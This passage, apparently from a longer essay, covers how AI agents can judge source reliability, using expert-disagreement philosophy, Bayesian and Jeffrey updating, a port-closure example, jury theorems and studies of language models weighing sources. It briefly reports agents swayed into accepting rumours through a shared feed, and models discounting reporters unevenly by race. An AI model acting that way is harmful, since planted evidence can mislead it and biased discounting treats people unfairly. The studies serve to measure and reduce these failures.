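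People usually assess who is speaking and what they are saying, rather than trusting blindly or demanding proof. Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and other cognitive scientists call this *epistemic vigilance*. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) describes it as "reasoning about why someone is telling you something" and argues that it belongs in some tasks and not others. A reader can check a mathematical proof step by step, so its author's identity is irrelevant. But when a reader can't check a claim, the speaker's expertise and motives are part of the evidence.

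Language models respond to sources, but often in a confused way. Loi's preregistered study of five chat systems and one automated evaluator attributed the same short arguments to different organisations. GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of a national-security argument at 0.359 when it came from CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it came from College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the ratings were 0.742 and 0.721 respectively. A constant preference for one organisation can't explain both pairs, because the gap depended on the argument. GPT-4o, an older model, showed no such gap large enough for Loi to treat as notable.

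Some of the model-written evaluations that Loi examined included doubts about whether CODEPINK would hold such a position. Loi warns that a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its score. The doubts are reasonable, but they concern who made the argument, not how strong it is. If CODEPINK had argued against its usual position, that might have been a reason to trust it more, since people who speak against their own side often suffer for it. A vigilant agent therefore needs to judge separately whether the source made the argument, how credible the source is on the matter, and how good the argument is.

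### Choosing between experts

Vigilance is most needed when experts disagree. Suppose one marine engineer says a crack in the quay wall will force the port to close, and another says it is harmless. Goldman asks whether a novice who can't judge the engineering could still have good reason to believe one of them over the other. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes judging the issue oneself from judging the experts, and calls the first approach extremely unpromising because experts are better trained. An AI agent is an unusual novice because it may know a good deal of engineering, even though it has not seen the wall.

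Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to judge experts, one of which is the arguments they give. The novice usually can't assess the technical premises, but can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some standing. Goldman takes this as a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that debating skill and coaching can create the same impression. An agent can easily obtain arguments, but anyone with a language model can now produce a fluent answer to every objection with little effort, and models can judge an argument rigorous when it only looks that way. The agent does better to check the premises that don't take an engineer to verify, such as the date of the last inspection.

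Another is agreement from other experts. Goldman says that a guru's opinion gains nothing from a crowd of followers who repeat whatever he says. He argues that a second expert's agreement adds support only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false, so a follower who repeats 80 per cent of the guru's opinions, true and false alike, also adds nothing. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle doesn't hold in general and that Goldman's proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Copying can be informative if, for example, the follower chose the guru after comparing several candidates, because that choice gives others some evidence that the guru is reliable.

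This dispute matters less to an agent than how easily agreement can be faked. One person can open fifty accounts and make them all agree, but it is harder to fake reports from two engineers who each inspected the wall. The agent should therefore look for sources with separate access to the facts and give little weight to how many sources agree.

Experts' appraisals of other experts, including formal credentials, are also easy to find, but people can easily invent them, for example by writing "chartered engineer" under a post. An agent can often check a title in the issuing body's register, but a listing there shows only that the profession accepted the person. If the whole profession shares a mistaken belief, it will accept people who hold that belief.

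Goldman's next kind of evidence is the experts' interests and biases. He cites an analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. The gap is a reason for caution, though it doesn't prove that the company studies were wrong, since companies may choose to fund studies of drugs that already look promising. An agent can look up declared funding, but people also hide their interests. For example, a rival port's marketing department can post as a lorry driver. Loi notes that admitting a weakness can also be a persuasive technique. A visible motive to deceive is therefore good evidence against a source, but failing to find one is only a weak reason to trust it.

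Goldman thinks past track records may be the best of the five. A novice can judge some of them without expertise, because some claims become easy to check later. In 2000, an ordinary person could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will be able to see. If someone is repeatedly right about such things in advance, a novice can infer that they know something, even without knowing what it is. Guessing is a less likely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of thousands and it works.

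Goldman concedes that novices can only occasionally get such records, and that a juror has no chance to look for them. An agent can do better because it can store thousands of forecasts and check them later. But records can be fraudulent. With 1,024 accounts, a swindler can post every possible sequence of ten yes-or-no forecasts. One account will be right all ten times, and he can delete the other 1,023. To guard against this, the agent should save forecasts as it finds them, before anyone knows the outcome, and keep the failed forecasts of accounts that are later deleted. Even then, a swindler can make honest forecasts for a year so that people will believe a single lie.

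### Sources that certify themselves

A track record is no evidence that a source is reliable if the answers used to score it came from the source itself. Jonathan Vogel describes a driver called Roxanne who trusts her petrol gauge and never checks it against anything else. Each time she sees the gauge read "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was therefore right. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Each step looks harmless, but a gauge stuck on "full" would get the same perfect score.

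An agent can easily do the same thing without anyone noticing. It might accept a website's claims, store them as facts, and later score the website's accuracy against them. If a developer asks a model to grade its own answers, the model will tend to pass any error that comes from a misconception it still has. Bootstrapping can also involve several outlets. If a second website had reported the rabies deaths based on DuckDuckGo's summary, an agent might have counted that report as confirmation of the WKNA49 story the summary came from.

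An agent can still detect some unreliable sources by checking whether they contradict themselves. If a website gives two different closing times for the same gate on the same day, at least one of them is wrong. This check can't show that a source is reliable, because a source can repeat the same error every time.

### The circularity argument and the best reply

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that designing AI to resist misinformation runs into a circle of this kind. To know that the claims a system flags are misinformation, its designers must know that the process that selected them is reliable, but they can't know that without already knowing that the flagged claims are misinformation. This is essentially the problem of the criterion applied to software.

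According to the article, identifying the right expert consensus is hardly easier than identifying the truth, so deferring to consensus does little to help designers avoid the problem. Some experts join a consensus for practical reasons while keeping their objections, and consensus changes over time. Claims as settled as "the Sun is a star" are safe, but few claims are that settled, and a system that gets them right may still fail on disputed questions.

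The article proposes relying on human intermediaries, such as journalists and campaign groups, who challenge one another in public, with AI as one more fallible participant. It admits that dishonest intermediaries can copy whatever honest ones do to win trust. The process is also slow, and a haulage company can't wait for a public debate before tomorrow's departure. The article mainly criticises AI that suppresses or demotes claims for everybody. An agent deciding whether to believe one post about a port isn't suppressing anything, so the worry about censorship hardly applies to it, but it still needs some way out of the circle.

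The best reply starts from a condition in the argument itself. The reasoning is circular only if designers have no independent access to either the truth of the claims or the reliability of the process, and sometimes they have it. By Wednesday evening, the company's own lorries will have entered the port or found the gates shut, so the agent can check what the driver wrote on Tuesday without trusting the forum. Fricker makes the same point about people, arguing that many independent confirmations of what a speaker says are inductive grounds for trusting that speaker more generally.

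The agent has not escaped the regress, because it learned about Wednesday from a vehicle tracker, which can also be wrong. But the tracker's errors are independent of the driver's, so the two are unlikely to be wrong together repeatedly. Roxanne's test lacked this independence, because whenever the gauge was wrong, the answer key was wrong too. The reply also covers sources the agent has not checked itself. According to Goldman, a novice who has verified a few experts can reasonably use their judgement of others, and can expect people trained by those experts to have some of their skill.

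### Where track records stop helping

A short record of good predictions may reflect luck. Huang, in *Track Records*, simulated a community of scientists who each tossed the same biased coin and tried to work out how often it landed heads. They could all see how well each of them had predicted earlier tosses. When they also moved their opinions towards those of the scientists with the best records, they were less accurate on average than when they relied only on their own tosses. Some scientists had predicted well at first by chance, and their mistaken opinions spread. Once everyone held similar opinions, it was hard to tell the scientists apart even by a long record.

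Accuracy improved greatly when the simulated scientists ignored one another until they had seen fifty tosses, and modestly when half of them chose their informants at random. Huang's model is very simple, and in a similar simulation by other researchers, in which trust grew slowly, the community did learn to rely on its most accurate members. The risk still matters for a company that runs many agents on one shared list of trusted sources, because a source that was lucky in its first week could influence all of them.

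A source's justification is even harder to judge when the event is rare. Suppose the port closes without warning on three days a year. A forum user who writes "open tomorrow" every evening will be right 99 per cent of the time and miss every closure. The agent needs the user's record on closures, but a year provides only three cases. The agent could use his record on more common events, such as long queues, but only if he learns about queues and closures in the same way.

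On value-laden questions, there may be no result to check. If one expert says that the port should close to protect the workers' health and another says that the jobs matter more, nothing that happens afterwards will show which of them was right. The agent can check their predictions about injuries and lay-offs, but accurate predictions don't settle how to weigh injuries against lay-offs. The agent should report the disagreement as one about values rather than choose the expert with the better record.

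Most sources on the open web have no track record. Accounts are free, so a swindler who has lost his reputation can start again under another name, but it would be unfair to treat every new source as a liar. The driver who wrote about the port is new to the agent, and he was writing about a rare event. The agent has only indirect evidence about him, such as how often other users of the same forum have been right about closures.

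## Updating on a single report

Suppose the agent's designer has checked several years of evening posts about the port on the drivers' forum. A typical user wrote "closed" 80 per cent of the time before a closure and 10 per cent of the time before a normal opening, when they otherwise wrote "open". Before reading tonight's post, the agent has a credence of 5 per cent that the port will close tomorrow, based on the season and the weather forecast. The agent can use these three numbers to calculate how much one post should change that credence.

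### Conditioning on the report

*Conditioning* on a piece of evidence means adopting the credence a claim would have if the evidence were true. The result depends on what the agent treats as its evidence. If it conditions on the closure itself, its credence that the port is closed rises from 5 to 100 per cent, because the port is certainly closed if it is closed. It would become just as certain of any sentence it read, whoever wrote it.

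An agent that reads the forum post "The port will be closed tomorrow" has observed that a user wrote those words. He could have written them even if the port will be open, so conditioning on the post leaves some room for error. The agent also has to consider how likely he was to write them if the port will close, and how likely if it won't.

### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Let C stand for "the port will close", O for "the port will open" and R for "the driver wrote that it will close". P(C | R) means the probability of C given R. Bayes' rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, gives one equation for each outcome:

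P(C | R) = P(R | C) × P(C) / P(R)

P(O | R) = P(R | O) × P(O) / P(R)

P(R), the overall probability of such a post, is awkward to estimate, but dividing the first equation by the second removes it:

P(C | R) / P(O | R) = P(C) / P(O) × P(R | C) / P(R | O)

The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The old odds of a closure are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is 80 per cent divided by 10 per cent, which is 8. The new odds are therefore 8 to 19, a probability of 8/27, or about 30 per cent.

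Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 evenings, 50 come before a closure, and the user writes "closed" on 40 of them. The other 950 come before an open day, and he writes "closed" on 95 of those. He writes "closed" 135 times in all and is right 40 times.

This user is right on almost 90 per cent of evenings, yet about 70 per cent of his closure warnings are false, because closures are rare. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much weight a report deserves. A user who writes "open" every evening is usually right, but his likelihood ratio is 1, so the agent learns nothing from his posts.

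If the driver had written "open" instead, the likelihood ratio would have been 20/90 and the agent's credence in a closure would have fallen to about 1.2 per cent. The average of 30 per cent and 1.2 per cent, weighted by how often each post occurs, is the original 5 per cent. So if an agent expects a search to raise its credence on average, its current credence is wrong.

The agent should also consider how it found the post. Suppose ten drivers independently post about the port every evening, and the agent searches for "port closed". It will find a post if any of the ten wrote "closed", which happens on 65 per cent of evenings before an open day and practically every evening before a closure. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.5, and the agent's credence should rise only to about 7.5 per cent. The agent should decide whose posts to read before it knows what they wrote, so that each post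 keeps its full weight as evidence.

### Uncertain reports and Jeffrey's rule

Ordinary conditioning treats the report as certain. An agent that reads a clear post can usually accept this, but suppose the driver left a crackly voicemail and may have said either "closed" or "clear". The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. The agent works out its credence under each reading and averages them, weighting each by how probable that reading now is:

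new P(C) = P(C | R) × new P(R) + P(C | not R) × new P(not R)

If the agent is 90 per cent sure that he said "closed", its credence in a closure should be 0.9 × 29.6 plus 0.1 × 1.2, or about 27 per cent.

The 90 per cent has to be the agent's credence that the driver said "closed" after it has considered everything, including how seldom drivers report closures. This is different from the accuracy of speech-recognition software that transcribes each word correctly 90 per cent of the time. Drivers say "closed" on only 13.5 per cent of evenings, so when the software transcribes "closed", the probability that the driver said it is about 58 per cent. The agent's credence in a closure should then be about 18 per cent. An agent that uses the software's accuracy in Jeffrey's rule will raise that credence too far.

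The rule also assumes that the voicemail affects only how probable each reading is. If the agent can hear a queue of lorries sounding their horns behind the driver, the recording is evidence about the port as well as about his words, and the rule doesn't cover that extra evidence.

Jeffrey's rule suits a fallibilist because it lets an agent learn from something without becoming certain of it. A credence of 1 means infinite odds, which stay infinite when multiplied by any likelihood ratio above zero, so no evidence that is even slightly compatible with the claim can lower the credence. Suppose the port authority announces a closure and the agent sets its credence to 1. If a company driver then phones from inside the port, the agent can't revise its view. If it had stopped at 0.999, evidence 2,000 times more probable with an open port than with a closed one would have lowered its credence to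 about 0.33.

A credence of 0 has the same problem, because no evidence can raise it. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid both extremes *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. Designers can break the rule by accident, such as by rounding credences to whole percentages, which turns 99.7% into 100%.

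### Sources of unknown reliability

The calculation so far used known rates for a typical forum user. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann have modelled a source whose reliability is in doubt. In a simple version, a reliable source says "closed" exactly when the port is going to close, while an unreliable source says it at some fixed rate regardless. The agent doesn't know which kind it is dealing with, so each report changes its credence about both the source and the port.

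Suppose the agent's trust in a source, meaning its credence that the source is reliable, is 70 per cent, and unreliable sources say "closed" half the time. Take 2,000 evenings with a 5 per cent prior, meaning the credence before the report:

- On the 100 evenings before a closure, the source is reliable 70 times and says "closed" every time. It is unreliable 30 times and says "closed" on 15 of them.
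- On the 1,900 evenings before an open day, the source is unreliable 570 times and says "closed" on 285 of them. When it is reliable, it never does.

That makes 370 reports of a closure. Of these, 85 are true, so the claim rises only to 23 per cent. Just 70 come from a reliable source, so trust falls from 70 to 19 per cent. The same report has a very different effect when a closure was already likely:

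| Prior credence in a closure | After the report | Trust in the source (70% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 19% |
| 20% | 59% | 48% |
| 50% | 85% | 70% |
| 80% | 96% | 79% |

Trust stays the same at a 50 per cent prior because reliable and unreliable sources would then say "closed" equally often. If *t* is the trust before the report, *h* the prior credence in the claim and *a* the rate at which unreliable sources make it, the new trust is *th* / (*th* + (1 − *t*)*a*). Trust rises when *h* is greater than *a* and falls when *h* is smaller.

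### Surprising claims

In this model, a surprising claim mostly lowers the agent's trust in its source. WKNA49's story that Trump had died of rabies should have lowered an agent's trust in WKNA49 much more than it raised the agent's credence that he had died. Hume made the related argument that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. In the port example, a report needs a likelihood ratio above 19 to make a closure more likely than not.

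But a claim can be very improbable without being surprising in this sense. Suppose a terminal has 10,000 numbered bays and a source says that a container is in bay 4,817. The prior probability is 0.01 per cent, and an unreliable source that picks a number at random also has a 0.01 per cent chance of naming that bay. Since *h* equals *a*, trust stays at 70 per cent and the agent's credence that the container is in bay 4,817 rises to 70 per cent. A claim should therefore count against its source only if unreliable sources make it more often than it comes true. This is likely with claims about closures, scandals and celebrity deaths, because people invent them to get attention.

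Under this model, the agent loses trust in anyone who is first to report bad news, even when the news is true. Suppose the driver has read an official notice and correctly reports that the port will close, but the agent's trust in him drops to 19 per cent. If he reports something the next day that the agent considers 50 per cent likely, the agent will raise it only to 59 per cent, compared with 85 per cent if he had not mentioned the port. If the agent's prior was too low, it will lose trust in its best sources because they know more than it does.

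An agent can limit this problem by remembering why its trust fell. If the closure is confirmed, trust in the driver should rise to 82 per cent, above its starting level. If the port opens, trust should fall to zero, because this model assumes that reliable sources never make mistakes. A more realistic model would allow them a few. The current 19 per cent is the average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that stores only "closure 23 per cent, driver 19 per cent" loses the connection between them and won't know to restore its trust in the driver if the closure is confirmed.

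### Learning from a track record

Suppose the agent has checked twenty of another user's reports and found 18 right and 2 wrong. A common way to estimate his reliability is to treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally probable before the checks, then apply Bayes' rule, which gives an estimate of (right + 1) / (right + wrong + 2). Here that is 19/22, or about 86 per cent, with a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies roughly between 70 and 97 per cent. The simple proportion of correct reports is 90 per cent, but that method would rate a user 100 per cent reliable after one correct report, which a single report can't justify. The Bayesian estimate in that case is 2/3.

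If he is equally accurate before closures and before open days, his likelihood ratio is 19/3, about 6.3, and his report would raise a 5 per cent prior to 25 per cent. But most of his twenty reports were probably about open days, so they are weaker evidence of his accuracy before closures. Ideally, the agent should keep separate counts for closures and open days.

The designer can base the starting point on a sample instead of keeping it neutral. If 60 per cent of sampled posts on the forum were right, she can start each new user with an imaginary record of six right and four wrong. A user with 18 right and 2 wrong would then have an estimated reliability of 24/30, or 80 per cent. Real results outweigh a small imaginary record sooner than a large one, so a designer who is unsure how typical her sample was should keep the imaginary record small.

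A source can also become less reliable, for example if someone sells a trusted account, so some systems give recent results more weight. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes an agent memory that estimates the reliability of other models acting as advisors. After each result, it moves its estimate part of the way towards that result. When the experimenters made six advisors give misleading information more often, the memory's estimates fell but stayed above the true accuracy of the worst advisors, so an agent using them would still trust those advisors too much.

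### Noisy sources and liars

A source that is wrong at random calls for a different response from one that is systematically wrong. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) makes the difference exact with a two-urn game. In one urn, 70 per cent of the chips are red, and in the other, 30 per cent are. Someone draws a chip from an unknown urn. If the chip is red, the odds that it came from the mostly red urn are multiplied by 70/30, or about 2.3.

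Now suppose the agent can't see the chip and a reporter announces its colour. If he tells the truth 80 per cent of the time, he will say "red" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 if the urn is mostly red and 0.38 if it is the other one, so the likelihood ratio drops to 1.6. If he tells the truth half the time, the ratio is 1 and the agent should ignore him. If he always lies, the ratio is 30/70, so hearing him say "red" is equivalent to seeing a blue chip.

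The reporter's reliability also limits how much his report can change the odds. Even if one urn held only red chips and the other only blue, a reporter who tells the truth 80 per cent of the time could multiply the odds by at most 4. A report can therefore be weak either because an unreliable driver is describing conclusive evidence, such as a notice on the gate, or because a reliable one is passing on a rumour that was weak evidence to begin with.

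At the port, a consistent liar might say "closed" before 10 per cent of closures and 80 per cent of open days. His warning would have a likelihood ratio of 1/8 and should lower the agent's credence from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. An agent should seldom conclude that a person is this consistent, because few liars lie every time, and one who realises that the agent reverses his claims can mislead it by telling the truth. Consistent error is more likely in a gate sensor that someone has wired backwards. Reversing a claim is also less informative when there are more than two possible answers, because ruling one out leaves all the others.

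### How language models weigh a source

Language models do most of this badly when a designer leaves it to them. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984. They then told the model that a named news site gave a particular answer, and asked again. The attributed answer was the true figure multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in reliability, which was measured by a composite of several published ratings. The benchmark, Learn2Discern, involved nearly 670,000 trials.

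How far the models updated was barely correlated with the site's reliability (0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) or its popularity (0.07). When two sites made the same claim about the same question, the models updated further for the more reliable one 51 or 52 per cent of the time. Counting ties as half pulls that figure towards 50, but models that gave reliability much weight would still have scored well above 50.

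These models are not recent, and GPT-5, the newest from OpenAI in the test, is more than a year old. Progress up to that point isn't encouraging, though, because larger and newer models were no better at favouring reliable sites. They were generally better at keeping correct answers, of which GPT-5 kept 92 per cent, and at moving towards the truth rather than away from it.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether two models were discounting a site's answer as hearsay because a user had relayed it. They either told each model that it had searched the web and verified the answer, or presented the answer as a search result. Neither version made the models noticeably more sensitive to reliability.

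The models failed partly because they had limited knowledge of which sites were reliable, and partly because they applied that knowledge inconsistently. When the researchers asked them to rate each site before answering, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones. The size of their updates had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings. Even a perfect reasoner would score below 1 on this second measure, because how far it should move also depends on how far the claim is from its first answer. Better information about sources would therefore solve only part of the problem.

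Asking for a rating first raised the correlation with true reliability from about 0.03 to 0.09. Telling models to check whether the original answer was correct helped them keep correct answers, and asking them to think step by step improved two of the measures of moving towards the truth. A prompt that described the task as Bayesian updating made models more sensitive to reliability, but also made them move too far in general and abandon more correct answers. The prompt told models to update "significantly" for reliable sources without asking how probable the report would be if it were false. A designer who wants Bayesian updating would probably do better to ask the model how probable the report would be if it were true and if it were false, then have ordinary code do the multiplication.

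A site's name can strongly affect a model's choices without making them better. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models that searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. It compared pairs of results, one of which met one fewer of the user's requirements than the other. When agents picked only one of the two, they typically picked the worse result 68 per cent of the time if it came from a site they favoured and the better one came from a site they disfavoured. When the sites were swapped, the figure was 2 per cent. The experiment measured which results the models preferred and did not test whether they believed them.

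Models also need to weigh a report against what they already know. In Learn2Discern, they used outside claims best on the sets of questions where their own answers were already most accurate, so they got the least from sources where they needed them most. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a source of the same reliability could raise a model's accuracy on questions it knew little about and lower it on questions it knew well. For all nine models tested, no rule based only on the source's reliability gave the best results. Bayes' rule avoids this problem because the prior carries what the agent already knows, provided that the prior is a sensible one. (Whether an agent can judge its own competence is a separate difficulty.)

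### Sources declared unreliable

In Learn2Discern, the models had to work out how reliable each site was. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) instead told the models how reliable the source was. They gave two small models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with the answer of a "predictor" and its stated accuracy. They said that when the predictor was wrong, it was equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options. A predictor with 25 per cent accuracy is therefore only guessing, and its answer should have no effect on the model's. Below 25 per cent, the predictor's choice of an option should count as evidence against that option.

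The table converts their results into the average factor, over 200 questions, by which the prediction multiplied the model's odds of choosing that option.

| Stated accuracy | Factor under Bayes' rule | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 4.9 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 3 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| 75% | 9 | 5.4 | 27.1 |
| 95% | 57 | 6.8 | 54.0 |

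Qwen responded almost exactly as it should to a predictor that was right 95 per cent of the time, and far too strongly to one that was guessing. Gemma hardly distinguished between them, so it gave too much weight to bad predictors and too little to good ones. Both models moved towards a predictor's answer even when they had just been told that the predictor was never right.

Both models became less likely to choose an option when Guo and colleagues told them that a professor thought it was *not* the answer. They seem to have had trouble inferring from a predictor's low accuracy that its answer was probably wrong. Warnings helped only partly, since attributing an answer to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still made both models more likely to choose it, by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 8 to 11 when it was attributed to the user's dog. These models are tiny by current standards,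 and the researchers leave open whether much larger ones behave the same way.

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested four larger models with extended reasoning switched off where possible. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added that "a source that is correct N% of the time" had chosen a particular wrong option. These are the shares of answers that switched to that option:

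| Model | 20% source | 50% source | 90% source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Qwen's row shows the clearest failure, because the stated accuracy made no real difference. The 20 per cent source is still of some use, since many of these questions have ten options and a guesser would be right only 10 per cent of the time, but it deserves far less weight than the 90 per cent source.

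The other rows are harder to judge. Without any hint, GPT-5.4 answered only 46 per cent of the questions correctly, so a source that is right 90 per cent of the time is much more reliable than the model. GPT-5.4 also had no way to identify the source's rare mistakes. It switched to the source's wrong answers least often, but this may reflect too little trust in the source. Gemma's 58.6 per cent may be closer to what Bayes' rule recommends. Ravikiran and Vohra warn that their figures measure responsiveness to the stated number and don't establish how much trust was right.

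Models can also disregard good evidence. Arnold and colleagues had ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models play the urn game with a reporter who told the truth 80 per cent of the time. The models weren't given this figure and had to estimate it from a short description of the reporter. Many answered 50 per cent, which treats the report as worthless, and their stated reason was to avoid using the person's race or age. In the configuration with the widest gap, this happened in 46 per cent of sessions with a Black reporter and 9 per cent of those with a white reporter. When the models made an estimate, they rated Black reporters as slightly more reliable, so comparing only those estimates would have missed the bias.

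Warning the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate made this worse, roughly doubling how often they treated a report as worthless. A track record did help. When the game ran for twelve rounds and the models learned after each one whether the report had been true, the gap in trust between Black and white reporters with identical records fell below 0.02 by the last rounds in four of the five configurations tested. A designer worried about bad sources should therefore, where possible, show the agent whether past reports were true rather than remind it to be careful.

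### How people compare

People also find it hard to ignore a source they know to be useless. In one experiment, 204 people repeatedly chose between two slot machines without seeing whether they had won. Instead, one of three computerised informants reported the result to them. Participants knew that one informant always told the truth, one did so 75 per cent of the time and one only half the time. An ideal learner would have ignored the last informant, because its reports were no better than coin tosses.

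Participants learned most from the informant that always told the truth, as they should have. But they were slightly more likely to choose a machine again after the coin-tossing informant reported a win than after it reported a loss. An earlier version of the experiment with 104 people found no such effect, so this result needs confirmation. Participants also favoured good news. They learned from wins reported by the two informants that sometimes lied, but showed no clear sign of learning from the losses those informants reported. They also gave extra weight to the truthful informant when they had just heard from an unreliable one.

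The size of these errors can't be compared with that of language models' errors, because the slot-machine game differs too much from a multiple-choice test. But people were clearly better than Qwen3-32B at paying more attention to a source when they knew it was more reliable.

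## Combining reports that conflict or copy one another

Suppose a second user of the drivers' forum also posts that the port will be closed tomorrow. The first post raised the agent's credence from 5 to 30 per cent. If the second driver is equally reliable and reached his view separately, his post also has a likelihood ratio of 8. The odds of a closure rise from 8/19 to 64/19, a probability of about 77 per cent. But if he copied the first post, he would have written "closed" whether or not the port was going to close, so his post has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the agent's credence should stay at 30 per cent.

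### Conditional independence

The agent may multiply the two ratios only if the reports are *conditionally independent*. This means that for someone who already knows whether the port will close, learning what one driver wrote is no help in predicting what the other wrote. If R₁ and R₂ are the two reports, C is a closure and O an open port, the condition is:

P(R₁ and R₂ | C) = P(R₁ | C) × P(R₂ | C)

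P(R₁ and R₂ | O) = P(R₁ | O) × P(R₂ | O)

Reports can meet this condition and still tend to agree. Two drivers who watch the same port will often write "closed" on the same evenings, because both are responding to whether it is open. The condition requires only that nothing else makes them agree.

Out of 1,000 evenings, 50 come before a closure and 950 before an open day. If the drivers are independent, both write "closed" before 32 of the closures and only 9 or 10 of the open days, because they seldom make the same mistake on the same evening. If one copies the other, both write "closed" before 40 closures and 95 open days, so they are right together a quarter more often but wrong together about ten times as often.

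Two drivers can make the same mistake without copying each other. Both may have heard the same rumour from a guard, or read the same faulty traffic app.

Usually the agent doesn't know whether the second driver copied the first. If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he did, the probability that he writes "closed" after the first driver has done so is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if a closure follows and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if not. The ratio of these is about 1.6, so the agent's credence rises from 30 to 41 per cent. With only a 10 per cent chance of copying, it rises to about 65 per cent, compared with 77 per cent if there were no chance of copying.

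Conflicting reports combine in the same way. If the second driver independently writes "open", the agent multiplies the odds by 20/90, and its credence falls from 30 to about 9 per cent. It doesn't fall all the way to 5 because these drivers' warnings are stronger evidence than their reassurances, a difference the agent would miss if it counted the reports as one vote each way.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

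In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet gave the best-known argument for trusting a majority. His *jury theorem* assumes that an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, that each has the same probability *p*, greater than one half, of being right, and that their votes are conditionally independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. If *p* is 60 per cent, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time with 3 voters, 75 per cent with 11 and 98 per cent with 101. If *p* is below one half, the majority is more likely to be wrong as the group grows.

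The theorem gives the chance that the majority will be right, which is different from the probability of a closure given the votes. Suppose three independent drivers post and two of them write "closed". The combined likelihood ratio is 8 × 8 × 20/90, or about 14. Closures are so rare, with a prior of 5 per cent, that this raises the probability of one to only 43 per cent, and the majority is still more likely to be wrong than right.

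The independence assumption fails more often. If 101 drivers all repeat what one traffic app tells them, and the app is right on 90 per cent of evenings, the majority is also right on 90 per cent of evenings, no matter how many more drivers repeat the app.

Many AI systems run several agents on one question and take a vote, but these agents are far from independent. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) reports forty runs of a single research agent on each of 830 difficult search questions. On average, a run answered 54 per cent correctly, but most questions were solved either by nearly every run or by hardly any. The jury theorem needs voters who are better than chance on the question at hand, so an average above half isn't enough. More votes can't produce a correct majority on a question that almost every run gets wrong.

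*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes agents that all read the same feed and, under majority voting, accepted a rumour more than half the time. A judge model that reviewed their conclusions did no better, even though it could read the original material.

### Between a copy and an independent report

Many reports are only partly independent of one another. Suppose two drivers from one haulage firm each look at the port gate after hearing the same briefing from their dispatcher. The second driver's report adds some evidence, but less than a report from someone unconnected to the firm would.

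If *k* sources give numerical estimates with equally large, normally distributed errors, and the correlation between any two sources' errors is *ρ*, they are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent sources by a standard formula. That number falls from *k* when *ρ* is 0 to one when *ρ* is 1. *ArcticSwarm* uses this formula but replaces *ρ* with the overlap between the documents that different runs retrieved. The average overlap was 0.178, so twenty runs counted as about 4.6 independent sources. The real figure may be lower, since the runs also used the same model and could make the same mistakes.

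*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) works out the equivalent for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65 per cent of the time. It measures dependence by the correlation between whether one report is correct and whether another from the same source is. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 3 independent reports when the correlation is 0, 1.70 when it is 0.3, 1.27 when it is 0.6 and 1 when it is 1. Moderate dependence therefore removes most of the value of extra reports.

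A designer can avoid double counting by telling an agent to count each source once. This works for copies, but it discards evidence when reports from the same source aren't copies of each other. If two drivers from the same firm made separate trips to the gate, the agent should count both reports.

### Estimating truth and reliability together

So far the agent has known how reliable the drivers are. Often it has only a set of websites that disagree, with no track record for any of them. *Truth discovery* is a family of methods that estimate which claims are true and which sources are reliable at the same time. They all rely on a loop:

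1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and accept the answer with the largest total.
3. Re-estimate each source's reliability as the share of its answers that match the accepted ones, and use this as its new weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the accepted answers stop changing.

The table shows three websites that answer four questions about the port. Site A is right every time, but the agent doesn't know this.

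| Question | Site A | Site B | Site C | Accepted in round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does the main gate close? | 20:00 | 20:00 | 18:00 | 20:00 |
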